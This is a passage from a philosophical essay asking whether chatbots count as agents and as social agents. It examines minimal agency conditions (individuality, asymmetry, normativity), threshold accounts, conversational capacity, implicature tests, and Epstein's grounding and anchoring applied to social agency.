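That compromise makes the priority thesis less definite. If there are several kinds of agency, we need to know which kind must come before social agency. Making a promise, for example, might require intentions even if simpler forms of cooperation do not. AbuMusab is interested in more than a bacterium's sociality, so he cannot settle the question just by setting a less demanding standard.

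Agency can also come in degrees above a threshold, just as a school can set a pass mark and still award different grades above it. A philosopher could require every agent to have some beliefs and goals and still say that adults have more agency than toddlers.

### The self-driving car and the anti-lock brakes

Symons and Abumusab also argue that threshold accounts are a poor tool for assessing machines. They say that if a Tesla crashes while on autopilot, we will divide responsibility differently depending on whether we think the driver was the only agent or the car was a second one. To judge how far to blame the driver or the developers, we must separate the car's decisions from the driver's. They don't think this makes the car a proper target of blame.

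Symons and Abumusab make a similar point about anti-lock brakes. Sensors measure how fast each wheel is turning. When a wheel is about to lock, a control module signals another device to release and reapply the brake pressure in quick bursts, which lets the driver keep steering. This happens too fast for the driver to be aware of it. They conclude that the driver is not morally responsible for what the module decides, and that we cannot always tie responsibility to the kind of agency we find in human psychology.

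However, an accident investigator could examine the brakes without deciding whether they are an agent. She would check whether a sensor gave a false reading, whether the module sent its signal and whether the driver pressed the pedal. She would ask similar questions about a burst tyre, which nobody considers an agent.

The investigator could not decide whom to blame from causal roles alone. If a passenger's sneeze startles the driver, the sneeze helps to cause the crash, but few people would blame the passenger. She also needs to find out what each person knew, what they could control and what they had a duty to do. These are facts about people. Symons and Abumusab rely on one such fact when they excuse the driver because the braking happens below the threshold of human consciousness. They also say that the brakes may extend the driver's agency, which suggests that the driver is the only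 agent in the car.

The autopilot is a more promising example, because it sorts what its cameras detect and selects among several manoeuvres. To explain the crash, the investigator may have to say how the software classified an obstacle and why it selected braking over swerving. Symons and Abumusab can call this explanation a description of the car's agency, while a philosopher with a higher threshold for agency can accept all of it but call it a description of software. Both sides would have the same evidence for blaming the driver or the manufacturer.

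Even if calling the car an agent were more useful, that would not show that it is one. Diagnosis would be easier if all fevers had the same cause, but that is no evidence that they all do. Symons and Abumusab hold that a chatbot's status cannot depend on its users' perceptions. If they are right, it would be strange if that status could depend on what makes an ethicist's work easier.

They could reply that we define "agent" to suit our purposes, so we should judge a definition by its usefulness. Brey accepts this test. He thinks a good concept highlights important features without hiding others, and that calling artifacts moral agents hides how they differ from people. The same worry can apply to calling them agents at all. At a May 2026 symposium held by IVADO, a Canadian AI consortium, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that calling AI systems agents may create confusion about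 responsibility, trust and moral standing (Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). A definition that helps an engineer describe a braking system might mislead the customers of a companion app.

Usefulness might also be a reason to set aside the question of whether a chatbot is an agent. The philosophers Behdadi and Munthe criticise the debate on artificial moral agency as conceptually confused and without practical effect. They would rather ask how far to include machines in practices that normally assume responsible participants. Anyone who cares mainly about practical benefits has some reason to take the same approach to chatbots, though AbuMusab advises settling the question of agency first.

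### List's functional definition

Christian List offers a less demanding definition that still includes beliefs and desires. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he defines an agent as something that has states representing how the world is, has states motivating it towards some outcomes, and can act on its environment on the basis of both. The definition depends on what each state does. A company might adopt a sales forecast, set a target for the year and hire staff to meet it. The forecast and the target could function as a belief and a desire even though the company feels nothing.

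Symons and Abumusab mention List because he compares AI systems with groups, and they take groups to show that agency may be possible without intentionality, at least in the conventional sense. But List's definition requires states that are about the world, and is better seen as a modest threshold account that keeps Davidson's general pattern and drops Himma's requirement of consciousness. At the IVADO symposium, the ethicist Dominic Martin proposed much the same three elements and suggested that the threshold for agency may be lower than people often assume.

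How low the bar is depends on what counts as representing and motivating. On a loose reading, a thermostat meets it, because it has a setting, a switch and a part that tracks the temperature. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also does not require human-like mental states. Its example is a robot that crosses a room and pursues complex goals there, although its beliefs about the room, if it has any, need not resemble a person's. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency, alongside goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and direct effects on the world, so systems can be compared without a single threshold for agency.

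The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued at the symposium that language models do not have the kind of states List describes. In her view, they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data. They may behave like agents, but that does not show that they have the beliefs, desires and intentions that make agency possible.

Hattiangadi is right that similar behaviour can have different causes, as with the recorded voice on the telephone. But calling a model statistical describes how it came to produce its words, and doesn't settle whether it developed states that represent the world in the process. If beliefs are real inner states, researchers have to look for them inside the model. Her argument is much weaker against Daniel Dennett's more permissive view, on which successful prediction is the test for attributing beliefs.

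Cossette-Lefebvre granted that AI systems interact and adapt, but argued that people give these systems their goals, whereas a true agent pursues its own ends. Jeff Sebo, who spoke on the same panel, warned against holding machines to stricter standards than humans, whose biology and upbringing shape what they want. The origin of a goal does seem to be the wrong test for agency. An employee who adopts a sales target set by her manager is still acting as an agent when she phones a customer.

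It is harder to say when a chatbot has a goal at all. Training may leave it with a tendency to give helpful answers, but a tendency alone is not a goal, since a river tends to run downhill without having one. A motivating state should combine with different information to produce different behaviour. Suppose a chatbot explains a fever in simple words to a worried child, gives a nurse the dosages and asks a vague questioner for more details. If an aim of being helpful would predict all three responses, there is a better case that something in the chatbot works like a goal.

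## Minimal agency and whether chatbots have it

A definition of agency can also leave out beliefs and desires and depend only on how a system interacts with its surroundings. Symons and Abumusab apply such a definition to chatbots. They take it from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 article *Defining Agency*, whose clearest example of an agent is a single bacterium.

Barandiaran and his co-authors complained that most definitions of an agent use words such as "goal" and "action" without explaining them. They started from a description they hoped nobody would dispute, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. From this they drew three conditions they called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They hold that something is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

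### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Individuality requires a system to be distinct from its environment and to draw the boundary itself. A desk, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A bacterium, by contrast, builds its own membrane and keeps replacing the chemicals inside it, so it would be a separate thing even if nobody observed it. Barandiaran and colleagues insist on this to avoid a regress. If an agent were an individual only because an observer marked it off, the observer would also have to be an agent and would need an observer of its own. They conclude that agents do not get their identity from "a community of other agents", though an agent may well need others to develop and survive.

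Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be a source of activity, which is hard to define. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. But when a bird glides toward a target, the bird is still acting, even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy. Another is to look for statistical patterns in which changes inside the system come before changes outside it. That doesn't work well either, because a person who dives off a cliff travels through the air in much the same way as one who falls.

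Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, modulation, in which an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. A slight movement of a bird's wing changes how the wind affects the bird, though the movement does not carry the bird. Symons and Abumusab contrast the bird with a drifting cloud, whose path depends entirely on its physical make-up and the surrounding air.

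The idea can be put in three equations. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of the environment:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

These two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. Both hold under a set of background conditions, such as the diver's feet being on solid ground. The asymmetry comes from the third equation, where p stands for some of those conditions:

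Δp = H(S)

When the diver's muscles move, S changes. This changes p, and she is now in free fall. The third equation holds only for a time, because an agent has to make such changes repeatedly but not constantly.

Normativity requires the activity to be subject to a standard that the system can fail to meet. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not actions, because she is not trying to achieve anything by them. A planet cannot deviate from the law of gravity, whereas a bacterium can fail to find sugar, and it dies if it keeps failing. The standard belongs to the bacterium because its own chemistry determines what feeds it and what poisons it. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

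A system can meet two of the conditions without the third. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets one of its needs, but the mother does the warming, so the kitten is not the agent. A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three.

Barandiaran and colleagues then combine the conditions into one definition. An agent is a network of processes, each of which would run down without the others, and it adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep the network going. They don't require the network to be alive. It could consist of patterns of nerve activity or even social habits, so the definition doesn't rule out an artificial agent from the start.

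### Opposite verdicts on chatbots

Symons and Abumusab find that chatbots meet the three conditions, at least at the level of conversation. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; journal version 2025) applies the same conditions to language models and concludes that the models fail individuality and normativity and only partly meet asymmetry. Barandiaran helped to write the conditions, so he is a good guide to what they mean, though not to whether they are the right conditions for agency.

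Symons and Abumusab require only "some level" of individuality, perhaps in the form of enduring boundaries. They find it in conversation, where a chatbot is distinct from its user, from other users and from people who don't use it. Barandiaran and Almendros require the system to produce or at least sustain itself. ChatGPT does neither, since people build it and keep it running. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say whether the system would be the input as the model transforms it, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

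The dispute is about whether a chatbot must distinguish itself from its surroundings or only be distinguishable from them. The 2009 article requires that it distinguish itself. The desk and the lamp are easy to distinguish from the rest of the office, but that does not make the workplace an individual.

A popular companion chatbot helps keep itself running, because its replies please the users whose subscriptions pay for the servers. Pleasing people can also help preserve something that isn't an agent, as when people keep a chair because it is comfortable, though a chair doesn't adjust to each person as the chatbot does. But the subscription money reaches the servers only through a company's decisions. If there is a self-sustaining network here, it includes the company's staff, and the company is a better candidate for the agent than the chatbot is.

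The two sides come closest to agreeing on asymmetry. Symons and Abumusab point out that chatbots shape a conversation according to their own internal constraints. If a user complains of a headache, for example, the chatbot might ask how long it has lasted. This question resembles the small movement of the bird's wing, because it changes what the user writes next and therefore what the chatbot must respond to.

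Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a language model is basically reactive, like a ball that rolls downhill once a prompt sets it going. They suggest asking it to think of a number and keep it secret. The model has nowhere to keep the number unless software lets it write the number down, because only text carries over from one step to the next. But they grant that each piece of text the model produces becomes part of its next input, so the model partly shapes what it does next.

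Needing a prompt doesn't seem to disqualify chatbots, since a cat that jumps up at a noise is still acting. A more serious problem is that Barandiaran and colleagues require the whole system to drive the activity. A company may add a separate, fixed filter that blocks certain replies, and on their account this would be an outside constraint on the chatbot rather than part of its own regulation. Symons and Abumusab note the requirement and say it might not apply to AI. Without it, chatbots have a fairly good claim to some asymmetry.

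The deepest disagreement is about normativity. Symons and Abumusab cite Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 built-in rules for ethical conversation, as evidence that chatbots meet this condition. Barandiaran and Almendros think that following such rules is not enough, because a language model has nothing at risk when it fails and engineers choose the measure of error used to train it. Its answers look purposeful because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

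According to Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent can still take over norms from society, provided that it can succeed or fail by them and that the result has some effect on it. A waiter did not make up the rules of good service, but if he insults a customer, he may lose his job or think less of himself. As with the employee's sales target, the test is whether the one who follows the norm has something at stake in it, not where the norm came from.

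While engineers are training a chatbot, a badly rated reply leads to changes in the model's weights, so failure does affect it. After training, a rude reply leaves the weights unchanged. Even the changes made in training do not show that the model was worse off for having failed.

Some human norms may not meet this standard. A woman who plays patience carelessly breaks no rule that her survival depends on. Barandiaran and Almendros deal with such cases by treating a person as both a living body and a network of habits that sustains itself. Barandiaran works hard to write a sentence correctly, for instance, partly because he identifies himself as a philosopher. But if self-maintenance includes maintaining habits, a defender of chatbots can ask why it should exclude a chatbot's settled style of conversation. The best answer is probably that habits fade without practice, as a pianist's do, whereas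 a model is unchanged after a year without use.

If following built-in rules were enough, much ordinary software would qualify as an agent on this account. A spam filter, for example, is distinguishable from the mail it sorts, works by its own settings, follows rules and affects what its user reads and answers. Symons and Abumusab could accept it as an agent of a very low degree. But then hardly any program would fail the agency requirement, and showing that chatbots meet it would tell us little about them. Symons and Abumusab have shown that chatbots meet looser conditions than those in the 2009 article. These conditions might still be a reasonable account of agency, but they need a separate defence.

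### From a conversation to two interlocutors

To show that chatbots have individuality, Symons and Abumusab reason that a conversation must have distinguishable interlocutors. This is odd support for the priority thesis, which holds that a chatbot must be an agent before it can be a social agent, because the conversation they use as evidence of agency is already social.

The strength of the inference depends on what "conversation" means. If it means social actions by two parties, the argument is circular, because nobody who doubts that a chatbot is an agent would grant that it converses.

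In a looser sense, a conversation is an exchange of messages that respond to each other. Few people would deny that chatbots take part in conversations of this kind, but the conclusion that follows is much weaker. Suppose that five employees of a phone company answer customers under the name "Sam". A customer can easily distinguish Sam from herself and may chat with Sam all afternoon, but Sam is not another individual in addition to the five employees. Similarly, a speaker's label in a chat transcript does not always mark a separate individual. A language model without training in dialogue will often answer a question and then write the user's next question as well, because both are likely continuations of the text.

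In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier argues that a model and its user produce text together, so the model is at most a dependent part of a "collaborative agent" that the user supervises. She therefore counts one agent where Symons and Abumusab see two interlocutors. Her description fits someone who prompts a chatbot for a standard letter and corrects the result, but it fits less well when a lonely user tells a companion bot about his day and has no idea what it will answer. Still, her account shows that useful exchanges with a model don't settle how many agents there are.

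The inference might also mean that the chatbot is an individual because people converse with it. The priority thesis could still be true as a necessary condition, since every social agent would still be an agent, but the order of explanation would be reversed because the chatbot's agency would have a social basis. This reading conflicts with Barandiaran and colleagues' claim that no community can confer an agent's identity, and with Symons and Abumusab's own view that a chatbot's status as an agent cannot depend on its relationship with humans.

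Symons and Abumusab's best reply is that conversation is evidence of a chatbot's individuality, not its basis, just as footprints in the snow are evidence that somebody walked past. They partly invite this reading, because they claim only a "prima facie" case and distinguish what makes something an individual from how we identify it. But they also write that chatbots differentiate themselves from other things "at the level of language and social relations", which fits the reply less well.

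The reply avoids the circularity if "conversation" has its looser sense, but we still need a reason to think the evidence is good. Footprints are good evidence because we know what usually makes them. Among people, fluent and relevant answers usually come from a living individual, but a chatbot's answers come from a trained model and the software around it, which could produce them without sustaining themselves in any way. Better evidence would have to be something that the format of a single chat could not supply. If a chatbot agreed to keep one user's secret and still kept it when other users tried to coax it out, that would be some sign that the party that made the agreement still existed.

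Symons and Abumusab could also say that individuality depends on the level of description. They cite Luciano Floridi's example of wine, in which a taster and a buyer attend to different properties of the same bottle. Perhaps there is no individual at the level of the computer chips but there is one at the level of conversation. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow for agents at several scales, but at every scale they look for processes that keep one another going. In a chat, each message depends on the one before it and prompts the next, and the exchange ends if either side stops. If anything here sustains itself, it is the conversation, which includes the user as well as the chatbot.

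### Van Lier's model of an agent

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, agree with Symons and Abumusab that the traditional requirements of belief and desire exclude too many animals, but they still want to keep a threshold for agency, unlike Symons and Abumusab. They define an agent as a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair.

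What is up to an agent depends on three factors. Its accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways it can deal with its environment, and it can add to that set. The external environment is everything else. These factors influence what the agent does, and its actions change them. An agent can also form goals that nobody gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food may learn from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and then try this on objects it has never seen another monkey open.

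The 2009 conditions count a bacterium as an agent and exclude present language models. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model leaves room for a machine with no metabolism but excludes single-celled organisms, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what they have experienced. This is a problem for AbuMusab's early remark that a chatbot is certainly an agent if bacteria are, since there is no single scale of agency on which a chatbot must rank above a bacterium.

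Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold against Symons and Abumusab by appealing to how we treat agents. The owner of a cat that likes pushing things off surfaces stops leaving mugs on the table. If language models were agents, they say, we would probably treat them like human agents and trust them with responsibilities. If the models merely have some agent-like qualities, we should keep safeguards in place. They conclude that having such qualities differs in kind from being an agent.

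This is a good argument for caution but a weaker one for a threshold. People also take precautions around things that aren't agents, such as moving their mugs away from a shelf that shakes when trains pass, and they don't necessarily trust an agent such as a cat. Hospitals give new doctors more responsibility gradually, which fits an account with degrees at least as well as one with a threshold. The model itself gives the threshold better support, because a long memory that never affected what a system did would not make the system any more of an agent.

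Under this model, the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. Developers tuned each one for a type of use and closely monitored what it learned from its users. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought engineers could build an agent by combining two existing designs.

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with characters run by ChatGPT. Each character began with a paragraph of biography and kept a record of what happened to it, which it used to reflect and make plans. The researchers prompted one character, Isabella Rodriguez, to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. The characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished what they knew. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents inside the simulation, although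 Park and his colleagues deny that they are.

The other design was Coscientist, a language model that could search the web, read technical documentation, run code and control equipment in a real chemistry laboratory. When users asked for a particular reaction, it could look up the conditions, calculate the quantities and run the experiment. Unlike Park's characters, which had a history but no access to the physical world, Coscientist kept no record from one experiment to the next. It also could not add to its four tools.

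### Memory, tools and long tasks

Newer products combine much of what those two designs had separately. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes systems that call tools, revise their plans, check their progress and continue until they judge a task complete. Many can also keep notes between sessions.

These additions make the most difference on van Lier's model. Two firms might use the same programming assistant, which at each firm keeps notes on past projects and writes small programs it can reuse. After a year, the two assistants would handle the same request differently because of what each had done. Each would then have an accessible history and an adaptive repertoire. It is less clear that they would have formed new goals, because an assistant that decides to write a test before it fixes a fault is still serving the request to fix the fault. However, van Lier and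 Muñoz-Gil counted the party guests' changes of plan as new goals, and by that standard some of these systems may already qualify.

Relying on external memory does not in itself rule out agency, although a critic might object that notes in a file are not really the system's own history. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Viewers do not doubt that he acts. However, he already wants to find his wife's killer before he reads any of his notes. The notes help him pursue that aim, and the film gives no reason to think that notes could give a system aims in the first place.

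Of the 2009 conditions for agency, asymmetry is the one that tool use increases most. A tool-using system can change a file or setting that determines what it faces next, much as a diver changes her situation by jumping. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such extensions increase asymmetry but deny that this is enough for agency.

Most of these systems still need something outside to start them, such as a request or a schedule. Ferreira thinks they lack the ability to judge whether anything needs doing. He imagines an assistant that receives an urgent warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. It might raise the warning at once, save the alert for a pause and summarise the messages later. But Ferreira treats this ability as a matter of how much agency a system has, and allows that a system that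 acts only when told could still be an agent. That seems right, because a plumber who works only when somebody calls him is still acting when he mends the pipe.

Ferreira also argues that a system could have memory, tools and planning and still not be an agent, because these parts have to work together so that commitments, limits and feedback direct the system's behaviour over time. His paper is purely theoretical, so it suggests what to look for in a product but doesn't show that any product has it.

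Long tasks also produce failures that a system can detect. Barandiaran and Almendros write that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them, but the same paper reports that newer models often have planning and self-evaluation built in. A programming assistant can run its code, read the error message and try again while its user is away. This strengthens the case for anyone who accepts built-in rules as norms, because the assistant corrects itself by the same standard over many steps. For Barandiaran and Almendros, the basic objection remains, because the assistant is no worse off if it gives up.

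Individuality changes least. Lasting notes make one assistant different from another, but they do nothing to keep it in existence. A program might qualify as an individual if it earned money, paid for its own servers, repaired its own faults, and would stop running if it stopped doing these things. Needing electricity would not disqualify it, since every organism also depends on its surroundings. Such a program would not have to talk to anyone, and a chatbot could become far better at conversation without becoming any more able to maintain itself.

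## What turns an agent into a social agent

Making a program more independent would not make it any more social. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) argue in *Interacting with Machines* that a machine could meet the strictest standards of autonomy, which people usually apply only to persons, and still not be anyone's partner in the full sense. So even if a chatbot is an agent, it needs something more to be a social agent. AbuMusab argues that this is the capacity to converse.

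### The capacity to converse

AbuMusab sets three conditions for conversational capacity. A chatbot must respond coherently and relevantly to what the other party writes. It must be able to keep this up for a reasonable length of time, including when the conversation takes an unexpected turn, and it must succeed reasonably often. Suppose a woman asking for help with a train journey mentions that her dog has been sick all night. A chatbot that asks whether she still wants to travel has coped with the turn, but a menu-based system that replies "Please choose single or return" has not.

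Developers of a menu-based chatbot list the turns they expect, so any other turn is unforeseen. A language model has no such list, so almost every message is unforeseen in that sense, and the condition becomes a test of how well the chatbot handles conversation in general.

AbuMusab suggests that a chatbot must succeed more than half the time, and that a rate of about 70 percent or higher is probably acceptable, since people don't always succeed either. But two chatbots with the same 70 percent rate could be very different to talk to. One might give irrelevant answers to three messages in every ten, and most users would soon give up on it. The other might answer well for an hour and then lose track of everything the user had said. AbuMusab discusses a limit of this kind in GPT-4, which he understood to break down after about ten thousand words. He still counts it as a conversationalist, which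 seems right because the user has already had a good conversation with it by the time it fails.

The conditions don't include beliefs or intentions, and anyone could check them by reading a transcript. However, AbuMusab defines the capacity as an agent's ability to converse with another agent that can also converse, and a transcript can't show whether that part of the definition is satisfied.

He is also unsure how much ability counts as conversation. He excludes menus and bots that follow if-then rules, but later tentatively places rudimentary customer-service chatbots near the bottom of a scale of conversational ability, alongside dolphins and signing chimpanzees. He leaves bacteria off the scale because they cannot converse. If the simple bots belong on it, they have some conversational ability, and his argument makes them social agents to a low degree. Leaving them off too would be more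 consistent, since a bot that fails at the first unplanned question does not meet his conditions.

### What the implicature tests measured

AbuMusab's main evidence that chatbots can handle real conversation comes from tests of whether they understand hints. For example, John asks Jane whether she is coming to the party tomorrow, and she replies that she has to babysit. She hasn't said no, but John understands that she isn't coming. The philosopher Paul Grice called such an implied meaning an implicature. In the tests, which Laura Ruis and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4 interpreted implicatures correctly 84 percent of the time, while people scored between 86.2 and 92 percent. Most other language models scored between 40 and 68 percent, which the researchers described as "close to random".

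GPT-4 therefore came within about two points of the human range, while most of its contemporaries would have missed a 70 percent standard. But we can't apply AbuMusab's standard for conversation to this test. A score between 40 and 68 percent is close to random only if there are so few answers to choose from that a guess is often right. In an open conversation, a random string of words would hardly ever be a relevant reply, so seven relevant replies out of ten are much more impressive than 70 percent on a test with two options.

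Jane's hint also takes up a single turn. Following it is evidence that a chatbot can give relevant responses, but not that it can keep track of a long conversation about the party, the babysitting and whatever else comes up. The scores are for models from 2023, and even a higher score on the same kind of test would not measure the ability to keep track of a long conversation.

AbuMusab also uses the results to argue that a conversationalist doesn't need higher-order mental states, such as beliefs about what Jane believes. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no such states, and points out that GPT-4 could interpret the hint anyway. This is a fair challenge to critics who deny that chatbots have these states but admit that they converse. A critic can still answer that picking the right interpretation is not the same as conversing. Someone with no settled view might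 instead reason that if following Jane's hint requires some grasp of what she has in mind, GPT-4's score of 84 percent is evidence that it had some. AbuMusab is officially agnostic about the mental states of language models, and the test gives him no reason to prefer either conclusion.

Some critics think a language model's test scores have no bearing on whether it is a social agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) grants that exchanges between people and language models are communicative in structure, but argues that only the human judges whether a reply was accurate, relevant or appropriate, using criteria from social practices to which the model does not belong. The paper treats this asymmetry as independent of the system's capability.

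The claim seems too strong if keeping score includes keeping track of what each party has said. When a user asks about a hotel she rejected on Monday, a chatbot can point that out. It is harder to deny that humans set the standards of relevance, but a child learning to talk didn't set them either, and nobody concludes that only her parents are taking part in the conversation. A critic would have to explain why the child already counts as a participant and the chatbot does not, perhaps by pointing out that her parents correct her and will one day expect her to correct others.

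### Payton and Epstein on social properties

AbuMusab holds that having the capacity to converse makes something a social agent because that capacity is a social property. Some properties, such as being money, seem obviously social, while others, such as being negatively charged, do not. *Social properties*, by Dee Payton, surveys four general ways philosophers have explained the difference. AbuMusab adopts the approach Payton defended in earlier work, on which a property is social if social factors are part of what it is to have it.

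Payton's example is charisma, which for simplicity we can treat as just being funny. AbuMusab adds that a funny person must be able to make others laugh and that others must treat her as funny, so we can't say what charisma is without mentioning other people. He thinks the same is true of being a conversationalist, which requires the ability to converse and people who treat you as someone to converse with. He says chatbots meet both requirements because people converse with them.

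Almost everyone will agree, whichever theory they hold, that the capacity for conversation is a social property, because conversation takes at least two parties. But this does little for the argument. The important requirement is that a social property makes its bearer a social agent only if it enables the bearer to perform social actions. The popularity of Google's search engine is a social property that does not meet this requirement. If we agree that a chatbot can perform social actions, it is a social agent by definition. If we doubt it, learning that conversation is a social property will not help, because our doubt was about whether the chatbot really converses.

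AbuMusab then borrows a distinction from the philosopher Brian Epstein to explain how a chatbot gets its status. A particular piece of paper is a dollar because the Bureau of Printing and Engraving printed it, and Epstein says that this fact "grounds" its being a dollar. He calls the general rule, that any bill the bureau prints is a dollar, a "frame principle". The facts that put such a rule in force are its "anchors". For example, Massachusetts law sets the conditions for first-degree murder, and their anchors include the legislature's vote, the governor's signature and court decisions.

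For chatbots, the rule would be that any that can converse are social agents. A particular chatbot's capacity to converse grounds its status as a social agent, and people's attitudes, beliefs and practices anchor the rule. Epstein rejects the theories on which a community's acceptance or its beliefs and practices anchor such rules. AbuMusab, unlike Epstein, allows any of the available theories of anchoring, and says his own argument would work, with adjustments, without Epstein's framework.

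AbuMusab has now given people's attitudes two different roles, and he doesn't choose between them. On the first view, being treated as a conversation partner is part of what it is to be a conversationalist, so a finished chatbot that nobody has used is not one until somebody writes to it. On the second, people's attitudes only put in place a general rule about what counts as a social agent. The unused chatbot is then already a social agent, just as a bill that slipped behind the printing press is a dollar although nobody has ever spent it. The second view is more plausible, since it would be odd for a chatbot to become a social agent only when its first user typed "hello".

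### Whether acceptance makes social agency a matter of opinion

AbuMusab argues that the capacity to converse is not enough without social acceptance. He imagines that nobody regards exchanges with chatbots as conversations, even minimal ones. People see them instead as an easier way to search, in which the program presents its single best result in a friendly form. Chatbots would then be nothing more than search engines, he says, even though the software could be the same as it is now.

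On his scale, a chatbot's degree of social agency depends on both how well it converses and how firmly people accept conversation as grounds for social agency. A chatbot could therefore become more of a social agent without any change in its abilities, because people had come to accept those grounds more firmly.

It isn't always a defect for something to depend on what people accept. Money depends on it, and dollars are still real. One sceptic's refusal to believe in a dollar doesn't make it worthless. AbuMusab could say that social agency works the same way, so that the community's rule matters and the opinion of any one user does not.

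But social agency doesn't seem to depend on other people's acceptance in the way money does. Suppose a traveller arrives in a village where he speaks the language perfectly, but everyone has agreed to treat what strangers say as noise. He asks for water and nobody answers. He can't have a conversation there and has no place in the life of the village, but he still has the capacity to converse and is still a social agent. A banknote that everyone refused would no longer be money, because it couldn't buy anything and nothing else would make it money.

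AbuMusab's own comparisons support this objection. He argues for counting chatbots as social agents by recalling that people have clung to narrow ideas about gender identity, interracial marriage and animal rights. But the people those ideas excluded were social agents all along. If social agency required acceptance, a majority's refusal to accept them would have made it true that they weren't social agents. AbuMusab warns that majority rule on such questions "can have dire consequences", but leaves open how much of a community must agree. His framework needs some answer, because without one we can't tell whether the rule about chatbots is in place today.

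People may also accept a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. The research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that designers make chatbots look like the messaging platforms on which people talk to their friends and family, which encourages users to understand them much as they would a human partner. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) report in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that the AI's advantage appeared only when it was labelled as human. It would be strange if a company could make its product more of a social agent by redesigning the screen or changing the label.

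The simplest repair is to remove acceptance from the account of social agency and keep it for social roles. Unlike the ability to hold a conversation, being someone's friend, colleague or therapist depends partly on how people treat one another. The repair would also fit better with Symons and Abumusab's view that people's perceptions cannot make a chatbot an agent. It will not satisfy philosophers who think that treatment by others creates agency. AbuMusab's account would change little, though, since it already relies mainly on the capacity to perform social actions.

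### Whether one social property is enough

AbuMusab holds that a single social property of the right kind is enough for social agency. He thinks sociality has many dimensions, including conversation and coordination. Army ants may coordinate certain tasks better than people do, but they cannot chat. Crystal Silver and her colleagues likewise distinguish affecting someone, as when a joke makes them laugh, from acting jointly, as when two people move a sofa. An average adult can do all of these things well. A chatbot may have only the conversational dimension, which AbuMusab thinks is enough.

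AbuMusab quotes the philosopher Andrew Lee's remark that mass comes in degrees but that it is "never a matter of degree whether x has mass". In the same way, an agent either qualifies for the conversational dimension or does not, however well it converses. AbuMusab therefore sets a threshold too, though it requires less than the ones he rejects.

To show that the usual requirements are excessive, he compares social agency with flight. Insects and birds have very different anatomies, but both fly, and it would be absurd to say that a bee can't fly because it lacks hollow bones. Requiring beliefs, desires and emotions for social agency may be just as arbitrary. He adds that our ancestors were social before they had all the mental capacities humans have today, and that chimpanzees are social without the full set.

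These comparisons work against anyone who demands the full human set of mental states, but less well against someone who demands only a few. Chimpanzees have desires and emotions even if they lack some of our more sophisticated thoughts, so they don't show that an agent could be social without any mental states. A kite can stay in the air as long as a bird, but we hesitate to say that it flies as a swallow does, because the wind and the person holding the string account for everything it does, not because it lacks hollow bones. People who doubt that chatbots converse think chatbots are more like kites than bees. They doubt that a chatbot has even one social property, so saying that one is enough doesn't answer them.

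### The search engine and the teddy bears

AbuMusab's examples show how much depends on his assumption that chatbots are agents. Besides the point about popularity, he argues that Google's search engine is not a social agent because it is not an agent even in the minimal sense and because users don't treat it as a social agent. He does not defend the first reason. By the loose standards that he and Symons apply to chatbots, the search engine may well be an agent, just as a spam filter would be. But even if it is, popularity is still the wrong kind of property to make it a social agent, so his conclusion would not change.

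A child may tell a teddy bear secrets and wait for an answer, but no answer comes. AbuMusab borrows a phrase from Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel to say that the child's side of the interaction is "thrown into the void". He puts gods, angels and imaginary friends in the same group, though he admits that believers will disagree about the gods and angels. The bear is obviously not an agent, but its inability to converse is enough to rule it out as a social agent.

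AbuMusab also excludes the bear that says "hi", because it can't converse, though he allows that someone might make a case for it by choosing a different social property. He could have ruled the bear out without discussing conversation by applying his rule that a social agent must first be an agent.

The last bear contains a sophisticated language model, and AbuMusab counts it as a conversationalist, along with the talking car in the 1980s television series *Knight Rider*. Suppose a child asks this bear what the moon is made of, then interrupts the answer to announce that she has lost a tooth, and the bear responds sensibly to both. It meets the conditions about relevance, unforeseen turns and success. Because AbuMusab defines conversational capacity as something that an agent has, the bear converses with her if language models are agents, but otherwise only produces excellent replies.

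Requiring a system to be an agent first makes no difference in the easy cases. The search engine, the silent bear and the bear that says "hi" are not social agents because they don't converse. Neither does the robot arm in the car factory, even though it counts as an agent on a minimal account. The requirement changes the answer only for systems that reply about as well as a language model does, which are the ones people disagree about. Readers who reject AbuMusab's assumption that these systems are agents can accept all three of his conditions for conversation and still deny that the talking bear is a social agent.

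### One model in two products

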